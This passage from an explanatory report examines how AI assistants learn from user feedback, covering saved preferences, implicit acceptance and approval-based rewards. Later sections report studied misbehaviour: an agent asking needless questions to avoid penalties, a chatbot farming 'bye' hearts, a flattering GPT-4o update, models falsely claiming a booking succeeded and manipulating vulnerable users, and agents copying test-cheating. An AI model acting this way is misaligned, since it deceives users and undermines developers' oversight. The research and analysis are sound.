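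Their alternative, C3PO, has GPT-4 invent requests that an instruction covers and "near-scope" requests that it only seems to cover. For an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone, one near-scope request was whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. C3PO trains the model to follow the instruction on the requests it covers and to keep its original answers on near-scope and unrelated ones. This cut the unwanted change to 0.15, but the score where the instruction applied also fell, to 0.56. Asking the model to reason about whether the instruction was relevant before answering did worse on both measures, with an unwanted change of 0.25 and a score of 0.40 where the instruction applied.

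The researchers designed all 100 instructions to apply only in some contexts, and the emoji example includes those limits. "Day before month" has no stated limits, so GPT-4 would have to guess which requests it covers before writing any training examples.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for coding agents that allows for this uncertainty. The system turns each correction into a rule for one project or for all tasks, with any conditions and exceptions. A rule stays inactive if its meaning or scope is unclear. A user's current instructions override anything learned earlier. Where possible, the system also prepares a check that can catch a violation before the agent delivers its work.

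These checks address the opposite problem, in which agents ignore preferences that do apply. In a test based on one user's past corrections, six models followed 31.6% of the relevant preferences with no stored rules, 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt, and 54.0% with only the relevant rules. Choosing the right rules made little difference on its own. The failures often came later, when an agent repeated a rule in its plan but didn't carry it out. With scoped rules and checks, compliance rose to 70.1%.

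TellOnce also reduced violations in larger tests with simulated users. On one benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna with TellOnce broke an applicable preference in 34.7% of its turns, compared with 73.6% with the best competing memory system. These figures don't include times the agent applied a rule where it didn't belong.

### Remembered preferences in the wrong situation

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models apply a user's saved preferences where they don't fit. It gave ten models the preferences of fictional users and asked them to write formal messages, such as a letter to a court clerk requesting more time. Some preferences suited the message, such as bold formatting, and others plainly didn't, such as jokes and emojis. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7% of the suitable preferences and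 86.5% of the unsuitable ones. GPT-5.2 was the most selective, applying 87.3% of the suitable preferences and 41.0% of the unsuitable ones.

The difference between the two rates works like Youden's J, with "apply" in place of "approve". It was 0.02 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.2. All ten models could recall every preference when asked, so they hadn't forgotten them.

A prompt telling the models to leave out unsuitable preferences helped a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the unsuitable ones fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its rate on the suitable ones fell only to 84.9%. The break-even calculation shows what this is worth. If an assistant applies a preference in a share $\alpha$ of the tasks where it fits and a share $\mu$ of those where it doesn't, saving the preference pays when

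$$q > \frac{\mu\,c}{\alpha\,b + \mu\,c}.$$

With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$ as before, the preference has to fit at least 33% of the user's tasks to be worth storing under the original prompt, and only 7% under the stricter one. An assistant that can tell when a preference applies can therefore usefully store many more of them.

Newer models still struggle when the clue lies in the user's circumstances. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations with the same saved preference and request, where the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two. In one pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to buy at a market. They can afford it in the first situation, but in the second their wristband has only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn.

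When Claude Opus 5 chose from prepared replies, it picked the pour-over in the first situation and the cheaper coffee in the second. When it wrote its own reply in the second situation, it began "Skip the urn" and sent the user to another shop.

This pattern was typical across eight models, including GPT-6 Astra. Their written answers used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs, and both answers were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3%. A stricter prompt raised Astra's share of pairs with two appropriate answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, a much smaller improvement than prompting made in BenchPreS. Prompting may have helped more in BenchPreS because a court letter makes the right tone obvious, while the coffee example requires the model to work out what the user can afford.

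The scoring is strict. Any reliance on the preference in the wrong situation counts as a failure, and Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities ("choose X if alone, but Y if with company"), which some users would find helpful. Even so, the result is a warning for methods like CIPHER that depend on similarity, because a preference can match the topic of a request when neither contains the fact that determines whether the preference applies. A classifier given only the preference and the request selected the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs.

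Memory can also worsen answers to questions unrelated to it. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six somewhat older models with four memory systems on 1,700 questions, checking for irrelevant personal details, repetitive answers and excessive agreement. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Some drop was almost guaranteed, because a model with no memory can't bring up a user's hobbies. The differences between memory systems are more informative, as those that build elaborate profiles tended to do worse than simple retrieval of past conversations. The memory systems returned entries even for unrelated questions, and the models gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

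### Preferences that have expired

A stored preference can apply to the right user and context and still be out of date. In an experiment from *TEPA* (2026), users reversed their earlier preferences and gave new feedback in the current session. After a complete reversal, an agent that added notes without removing any succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. The old notes were still on topic, so the agent kept retrieving them. Revoking outdated preferences brought performance back to about the level of the agent with no memory.

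*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found the same problem in recommendations. Of 25 errors by the best memory agent, 16 came from outdated memories it hadn't discarded. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent recommended a historical biography.

In both cases the users had announced the change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests a harder case, where an event in someone's life implies a new preference before they mention it. For example, a new parent may no longer want suggestions for restaurants at ten at night. But an assistant that updates its memory from such hints is guessing again, and *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, warns that incorrect updates can override preferences that are still valid.

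### When a profile makes the assistant agree more

Saved information about a user can also change answers in ways the user never asked for. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people, about 90 questions each. They asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this context, and had another model check whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking.

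A memory profile condensed from the conversations increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so information about the user does not fully explain the effect.

The study also tested two of the models on political explanations. Their answers moved towards a participant's views only when the model could accurately infer those views from the conversations. Some users may like explanations that match their views, but asking a political question isn't the same as requesting such an explanation.

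Memory can also make a model more likely to accept false claims. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 81.0 out of 100 for resisting false claims related to a user's interests. With the four memory systems, it scored between 37.8 and 44.4. A user's interests are a reasonable guide to which examples to give them, but they don't affect whether a claim is true.

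## Implicit acceptance: why keeping an output does not mean it was correct

Most outputs never get a correction. The user keeps the draft, runs the code or moves on to the next request, and a system that learns from its users has to interpret these actions. For example, if a colleague merges an invoice patch without leaving a comment, the merge is all the assistant has to learn from.

Keeping an output is a choice. A user does it when

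$$\text{cost of the flaws they noticed} < \text{cost of the cheapest alternative},$$

where the alternative might be editing the output, asking again, or doing the job by hand. Correctness doesn't appear in this comparison. A user may keep a patch because it is correct, or because its one flaw isn't worth ten minutes of work. They may not have read it, in which case they noticed no flaws whatever it contains. Or they may have asked three times, got three bad patches, and settled for the last one because a fourth attempt seemed hopeless. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced chatbot users often abandoned the conversation without giving feedback, and some hadn't realised that they could give any. Other participants nudged the output just far enough to get on with the task. A log that records only "kept" can't separate these cases.

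Suppose an assistant produces 100 outputs and 70 are correct. Users keep 95% of the correct ones, or 66.5. They miss the flaws in half of the 30 wrong outputs and keep all 15. They notice the flaws in the other 15 but keep 3 of them anyway. In total they keep 84.5 outputs, of which 66.5 are correct. Learning that a user kept an output therefore raises the chance that it is correct from 70% to only 79%.

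If $g$ is the share of correct outputs that users keep, $d$ the share of wrong outputs whose flaws they notice, and $t$ the share of those that they tolerate, then Youden's J is

$$J = g - \big[(1-d) + d\,t\big] = d\,(1-t) - (1-g).$$

Here J is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. J cannot exceed $d$, so even if users reject every error they notice, their checking limits how informative acceptance can be. If users become half as attentive and $d$ falls to 0.25, J drops to 0.15, while the acceptance rate rises from 84.5% to 90.5% even though the assistant has not improved.

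### How carefully people check

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give either the correct answer or the tempting one at random. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference (J) of about 0.13. This was an especially hard test, because the chatbot's errors were ones that people tend to make unaided. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

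Users also become less attentive over time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command. When a test replaced one of these requests with a plainly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support a feature that replaces the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had no project of their own to protect. Approving a command in advance also differs somewhat from keeping finished work. Still, users reject 39% of the plans that the same agent proposes, so they can evidently be critical when they have something substantial to read and haven't already answered many requests.

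Experienced programmers report more care. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all of them said they needed to modify it. In screen recordings of part of their work, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. For the general public, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that about three quarters of the Americans who answered a question on checking said they did it at least some of the time, which is compatible with almost any value of $d$.

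Public records of code review are harder to interpret than they seem. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) that AI agents had opened on GitHub. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had reviews involving people.

In projects with both kinds of request, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI requests and 31% of the human ones, so the low rate of review isn't specific to AI code. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% of their comments on human requests. A maintainer can also read a change closely without leaving a comment, so the lack of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody read the change.

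Some evidence suggests that people work harder on AI code when they discuss it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect greater care, or code that needed more fixing.

People may be slightly less critical of output that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that, in 9,830 conversations from January 2026, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context when the chatbot had produced something like a document or an app. But users may have tested the app somewhere the company couldn't observe.

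### From a keypress to code that lasts

Accepting a suggestion in a code editor takes one keypress, and developers often do it just to look at the code. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) tracked completions that more than 1,000 developers had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. They mostly left a completion whole or deleted it, and rarely reworked it much.

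Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, compared code with prose, using logs from older models. In short programming tasks, 62% of the accepted suggestions were gone by the end and only 14% were intact. In a separate set of writing sessions, 93% of the AI-inserted characters were still in the final text. One explanation is that faulty code tends to fail when someone runs it, which forces the programmer to look again, while nothing similar forces a writer to revisit a faulty paragraph. If so, keeping a paragraph is weaker evidence of correctness than keeping a function. But the size of the gap means little, because the two groups were different people doing different jobs, and the researchers counted whole suggestions for code and single characters for prose.

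A merge should be better evidence, because someone has to let the change into a shared project, but merged changes don't always work as claimed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests in which AI agents claimed to have made software faster. Of the 30 merged fixes they reran, 18 delivered the improvement, 3 fell short of the claim, and 9 produced no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 23 rejected fixes they managed to rerun, 6 held up.

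Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes they decided on. If the two samples were representative, these figures would imply that maintainers merge about 75% of good fixes and 42% of bad ones, for a J of about 0.34. But the samples aren't representative, because Qi and colleagues picked merged fixes that changed a test and rejected fixes that reported a measurement. They also tested the rejected fixes with a rougher procedure. The result is close to the 0.35 in the invented example only by coincidence, but the study does suggest that a merge falls well short of guaranteeing that a fix is good. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after scanning 1,210 merged AI bug fixes for new quality problems.

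Whether a change is merged also depends on who is deciding. In Qi and colleagues' data, acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, and from 33% to 84% with the project's merge rate for other AI requests. It was no higher for fixes that came with tests. Some of this may be sensible, since agents probably do better work in some projects than in others. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found the same pattern for suggestions accepted with a keypress, which tend to come from developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. Acceptance from someone who accepts nearly everything provides little information, so a system should at least compare each user's responses with their usual acceptance rate.

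Even a well-considered merge may not reflect the quality of what the AI wrote. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, point out that several conversations can feed into one pull request, and that users may undo the agent's changes or add their own fixes before merging. If every conversation gets credit for the merge, the system learns to repeat work that users discarded. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 pull requests inspected by hand, found that 15.4% of the merged ones had needed explicit reviewer involvement.

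One remedy is to wait and see whether the code stays, but the wait may need to be long. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74% of the generated code in their projects, and the code stayed unchanged for about 15 days on average. A check after one week could have counted much of it as a success.

Studies of how long AI code lasts also disagree, and Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, traced part of the disagreement to method by analysing the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub's Copilot, tended to outlast human code. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the result depended on the statistical method. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that people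 changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 found this after allowing for lines in the same project changing together, no more than would be expected by chance.

Developers don't always change code to fix it, either. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which developers modified AI-written files mostly to extend their features. Code can also last because nobody has a reason to open it, which is why the invoice bug lasted six weeks.

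The absence of a complaint is usually the weakest evidence, because staying silent takes no effort. *IEvoAgent* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 214,111 turns from the WildChat and LMSYS logs. After an answer without errors, only 2% to 5% of users' next messages expressed thanks or approval, and about three quarters continued the conversation. After most kinds of flawed answer, users commonly ignored the flaw and changed the subject. The same model labelled both the answers and the reactions, so some of the pattern may come from the labelling. The results still cast doubt on rules such as those in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which can count a smooth continuation as satisfaction.

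In *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026), users themselves reported being dissatisfied in 17.8% of cases. The researchers tested whether models could find these cases from what the users had written. On a score where random guessing gets about 17.8% and perfect detection gets 100%, the best result was at most 15 points above guessing. Users' words contain hints of dissatisfaction, but a system that relies on complaints will miss most of it.

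### The outputs that nobody judged

Much of an assistant's work receives no verdict. Wang and colleagues divided real coding sessions into 151,837 units, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. They could link 6% of the units to a merge decision, and for 4% they could measure how much of the code remained in the final merged version. Units without this data probably differ from those with it. Measuring how much code remained required tracing a saved code change to the unit, so the measure excludes conversations that frustrated users abandoned before saving anything, as well as useful explanations that involved no code.

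Selection also distorts what a developer can learn from later checks. In the example with 100 outputs, an audit of the kept ones would find that 79% were correct, making the assistant look better than it is. Rejected outputs are usually discarded, so nobody finds out how they would have performed. Qi and colleagues had to go back and run the 23 rejected speed-ups to learn that 6 of them worked.

People can also choose only from what they see. Researchers met this problem when search engines began to learn from clicks. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked people's eyes as they read search results, and sometimes changed the order of the results. People favoured the top results even when better ones were lower down. Clicks were more reliable as comparisons between results, because someone who passes over the first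 two and clicks the third probably thought it looked better than those two.

A simple model of this position bias treats a click as the product of two probabilities,

$$P(\text{click}) = e_k \, r,$$

where $e_k$ is the chance that the user looks at position $k$ and $r$ the chance that they want the result once they have seen it. Suppose people look at the first result 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time. Two equally good results with $r = 0.5$ will then get clicks 45% and 15% of the time. Dividing each rate by $e_k$ makes them equal again, and a search engine can estimate $e_k$ by shuffling the order for a small share of users.

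An assistant that offers several drafts has the same bias and can use the same correction, but it still learns only which draft the user preferred. If both versions of the invoice patch take their dates from UTC, the one the user chooses is still wrong.

With a single output, inattention has the opposite effect. A search result that nobody looks at gets no click, so it seems unwanted. A patch that nobody reads stays in the code, so it seems approved. A developer who knew how well users check could partly correct for this. If $R$ is the share of outputs that users reject, the share that is wrong is

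$$w = \frac{R - (1-g)}{J}.$$

In the example, $R$ is 15.5%, which gives (0.155 − 0.05)/0.35 = 30%, the true error rate. However, the formula doesn't identify the 18 wrong outputs among those kept, and it depends on a current estimate of users' attention, $d$. If $d$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the developer doesn't notice, rejections drop to 9.5% and the formula gives 13%, even though the true error rate is still 30%.

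### What acceptance is good for

Acceptance is still the most plentiful feedback a product gets. Users give it without extra effort, and they are the people the product is meant to serve. They may also care about things no test covers, such as whether a patch fits the way their team works.

Rejections are often more informative than acceptances. Users in the example reject 15.5 outputs, and 12 of those are wrong. A rejection therefore raises the chance that an output is wrong from 30% to 77%, while an acceptance lowers it by only 9 points. But people often don't explain why they rejected an output. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of the rejections that Qi and colleagues studied.

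A developer comparing two versions of a system can also make up for a weak signal by collecting more outputs. Suppose a new version gets 75% of its outputs right instead of 70%. With J at 0.35, the acceptance rate rises by only 1.75 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level, the developer needs about 6,400 outputs from each version, compared with about 1,250 if users judged perfectly. A popular product can collect that many quickly. The comparison is fair only if the two versions' mistakes are equally easy to notice, and a company that trains on its users' reactions, as Cursor does, can't assume that they are.

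Wang and colleagues' results are the best evidence here that such signals are worth using. They trained critics, models that predict whether an agent's work will succeed. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks with automated tests did no better than chance at predicting what happened to real users' code. Other critics were trained on real sessions, using the sparse outcome labels and another model's notes on the agent's behaviour, such as whether it had skipped testing. When such a critic chose among eight attempts at a benchmark task, its choice succeeded 15.9 percentage points more often than a random one, counting only tasks where the choice could matter. The notes may account for much of this improvement, because they covered every session. The type of outcome label also mattered, since critics trained on how much code remained in the merged version predicted better than those trained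 on the merge decision, despite having only about half as many outcome labels.

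## What models learn when users' approval is the reward

A weak approval signal can still show which of two versions of a product is better if neither was trained to earn approval. Training on approval makes the signal less reliable, because the model learns to do whatever users approve of, including things they would object to if they looked more closely.

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next. The programmer can see the whole suggestion before pressing a key to accept it, so acceptance measures the model's success about as closely as user approval can.

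### When a suggestion is worth showing

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of Tab's reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion when it estimates the chance of acceptance to be at least 25%, and otherwise shows nothing. A developer who wanted a different threshold $\tau$ could pay $1-\tau$ for an acceptance and $-\tau$ for a rejection.

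According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot used a separate filter in 2022 to hide any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab, the model that writes its suggestions, to learn when to withhold them. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect users' reactions for the next round of training. The resulting version makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate.

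The simplified reward also affects which suggestions the model prefers. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time gets 0.15, although the function saves far more typing. Cursor's real reward accounts for a suggestion's size, presumably for this reason. The simplified version would also give the full reward for code that a developer accepts, looks at and deletes a minute later.

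### How Composer avoided penalties

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, so its reward can go wrong in many more ways. Jackson and colleagues still reported improvements in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. An updated Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error.

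Tab gets a reward of zero when it shows no suggestion, because Cursor wants it to show suggestions only when its confidence is high. Composer learned to avoid a penalty in two ways that Cursor hadn't intended.

The first was the broken tool call, which carried no penalty until Cursor began counting it as a failure. Broken calls could have become more common without earning any reward, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. When training makes failed attempts less likely, it makes the alternatives more likely, including broken calls.

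In the second case, Composer learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it was never penalised for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise. A risky edit with a 30% chance of being kept then earns −0.4 on average, while a clarifying question earns 0. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalise excessive questions, and the rate of editing fell steeply. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

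Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people who are trying to get work done will object, which alerts developers to the problem.

This is plausible for hacks that users notice and dislike, such as a failed tool call. The needless questions are weaker evidence for it, because Cursor says it found them through monitoring. A user may simply answer a question that sounds sensible. The published figures might not have shown the problem either, because if Composer attempted only easy edits, more of its edits would stay in the code and users might well complain less.

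### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a test Meta ran on its chatbot, Meta AI, using the heart reactions that users can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the researchers trained a model to predict the chance of a heart and used its prediction as a reward. They combined this with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and tried three weights for the heart prediction. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

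| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message. The researchers didn't see this repetition at the middle weight, but that version still answered one user's greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you."

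The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, while messages containing "bye" rose from 720 to 2,800.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the prediction model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. When it later trained the chatbot to earn them, the rate of hearts rose as predicted, but helpfulness fell.

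This is evidence against Cursor's argument, at least as a general rule. Users gave the most hearts to the version with the most obvious reward hacking, so a company that looked only at their reactions would have released it. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading the responses.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in approval into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 5% of its answers, and users approve of flattering answers slightly more often than candid ones, by a difference of $\Delta$. Developers usually include a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength $\beta$. If approval depends only on whether an answer is flattering, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of flattery by

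$$e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

If users approve of 65% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones, $\Delta$ is 0.05. With $\beta = 0.05$, the share of flattering answers rises from 5% to 12.5%. With $\beta = 0.01$, it rises to 89%, although users' preferences haven't changed. A second reward that scores flattery lower can cancel the effect, but only if it has enough weight.

Users do seem to prefer sycophantic (excessively agreeable) answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 1,604 people took part in two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.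 They also became more convinced that they were right, and in the live conversations they were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

How much people prefer agreeable answers depends on who is judging and what they are judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, and by 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. The people who rate answers in deployed products resemble Chatbot Arena's users, and they are often judging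 answers about themselves.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of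 the ratings from that of the other changes.

The automated evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds some independent evidence from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the version was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. Like OpenAI, the reporters attribute this behavior to training that put too much weight on exchanges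 users liked.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Real users exposed the problem quickly, as Cursor's argument predicts, but only after other users had approved the update in the A/B test. One likely reason they approved it is that a single flattering answer is pleasant, and its reader has little to compare it with. After the release, people could share examples in public and see the pattern. They could also describe what was wrong, information that a thumbs-up or a return visit doesn't provide.

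OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let volunteers try some models early.

It is less clear how OpenAI changed its use of ratings. The company first promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In August, its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also described people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But a measure that covers a longer period can still reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to a sycophantic model, and the withdrawn update had itself done well on daily return.

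Approval is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from prepared comparisons between answers, not from a live product's ratings, so the study doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation. But it suggests that a model may be quite sycophantic before its users rate anything, in which case rewarding approval has more sycophancy to amplify.

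### Learning which users to manipulate

Some users are easier to please with bad advice than others, and a model may learn to tell them apart. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training small models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, an assistant's ticket-booking tool failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the model learned to give it.

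The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The other 98% didn't outvote them, because each conversation's rating depends on the person in it, and the model could recognise the vulnerable users from descriptions of their character. (The researchers report that the effect doesn't depend on telling the model that a user is gullible.)

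If 2% of users were vulnerable and all of them got terrible advice, 98 of every 100 conversations would still look fine, so an average would hardly show the harm. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as before training.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the safety scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

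These experiments used only simulated user ratings, which were deliberately made easy to exploit, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does.

A later study reproduced the effect with a different algorithm, but found that it varied with model size and setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three adapted versions of the same settings, with half of the simulated users vulnerable. When the model played a life coach, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). Larger models exploited them more when the model was a general chatbot giving advice on risky actions (+0.81) and when the exploit was to echo the user's political views (+0.72).

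The choice of algorithm may matter too. Williams and colleagues trained on the 10 best-rated and 10 worst-rated of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training data if its rating was high enough. Eshuijs and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compared five answers to the same prompt. This method mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write, so the model's earlier safety training offers some protection. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had at most 14 billion parameters. Results on the effect of size conflict, so it is hard to predict what current models would do.

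Ratings from an audience can have similar effects even when the model knows nothing about the individual. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Unwanted content, such as false product claims and disinformation, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The absolute changes were often small, such as a rise in misrepresentation from 2.3% to 2.6% in one model's sales pitches. The largest relative increase was in the other model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou also showed the first model's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained version in 56% of 925 comparisons.

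### Agents that copy accepted cheating

All of these experiments changed the model's weights. Approval can also affect a model whose weights stay fixed, if its input shows which earlier work users accepted.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. The agents got programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could pass by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Approval came from an automatic check that labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

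Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw an accepted submission in which a teammate had cheated went on to cheat themselves, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

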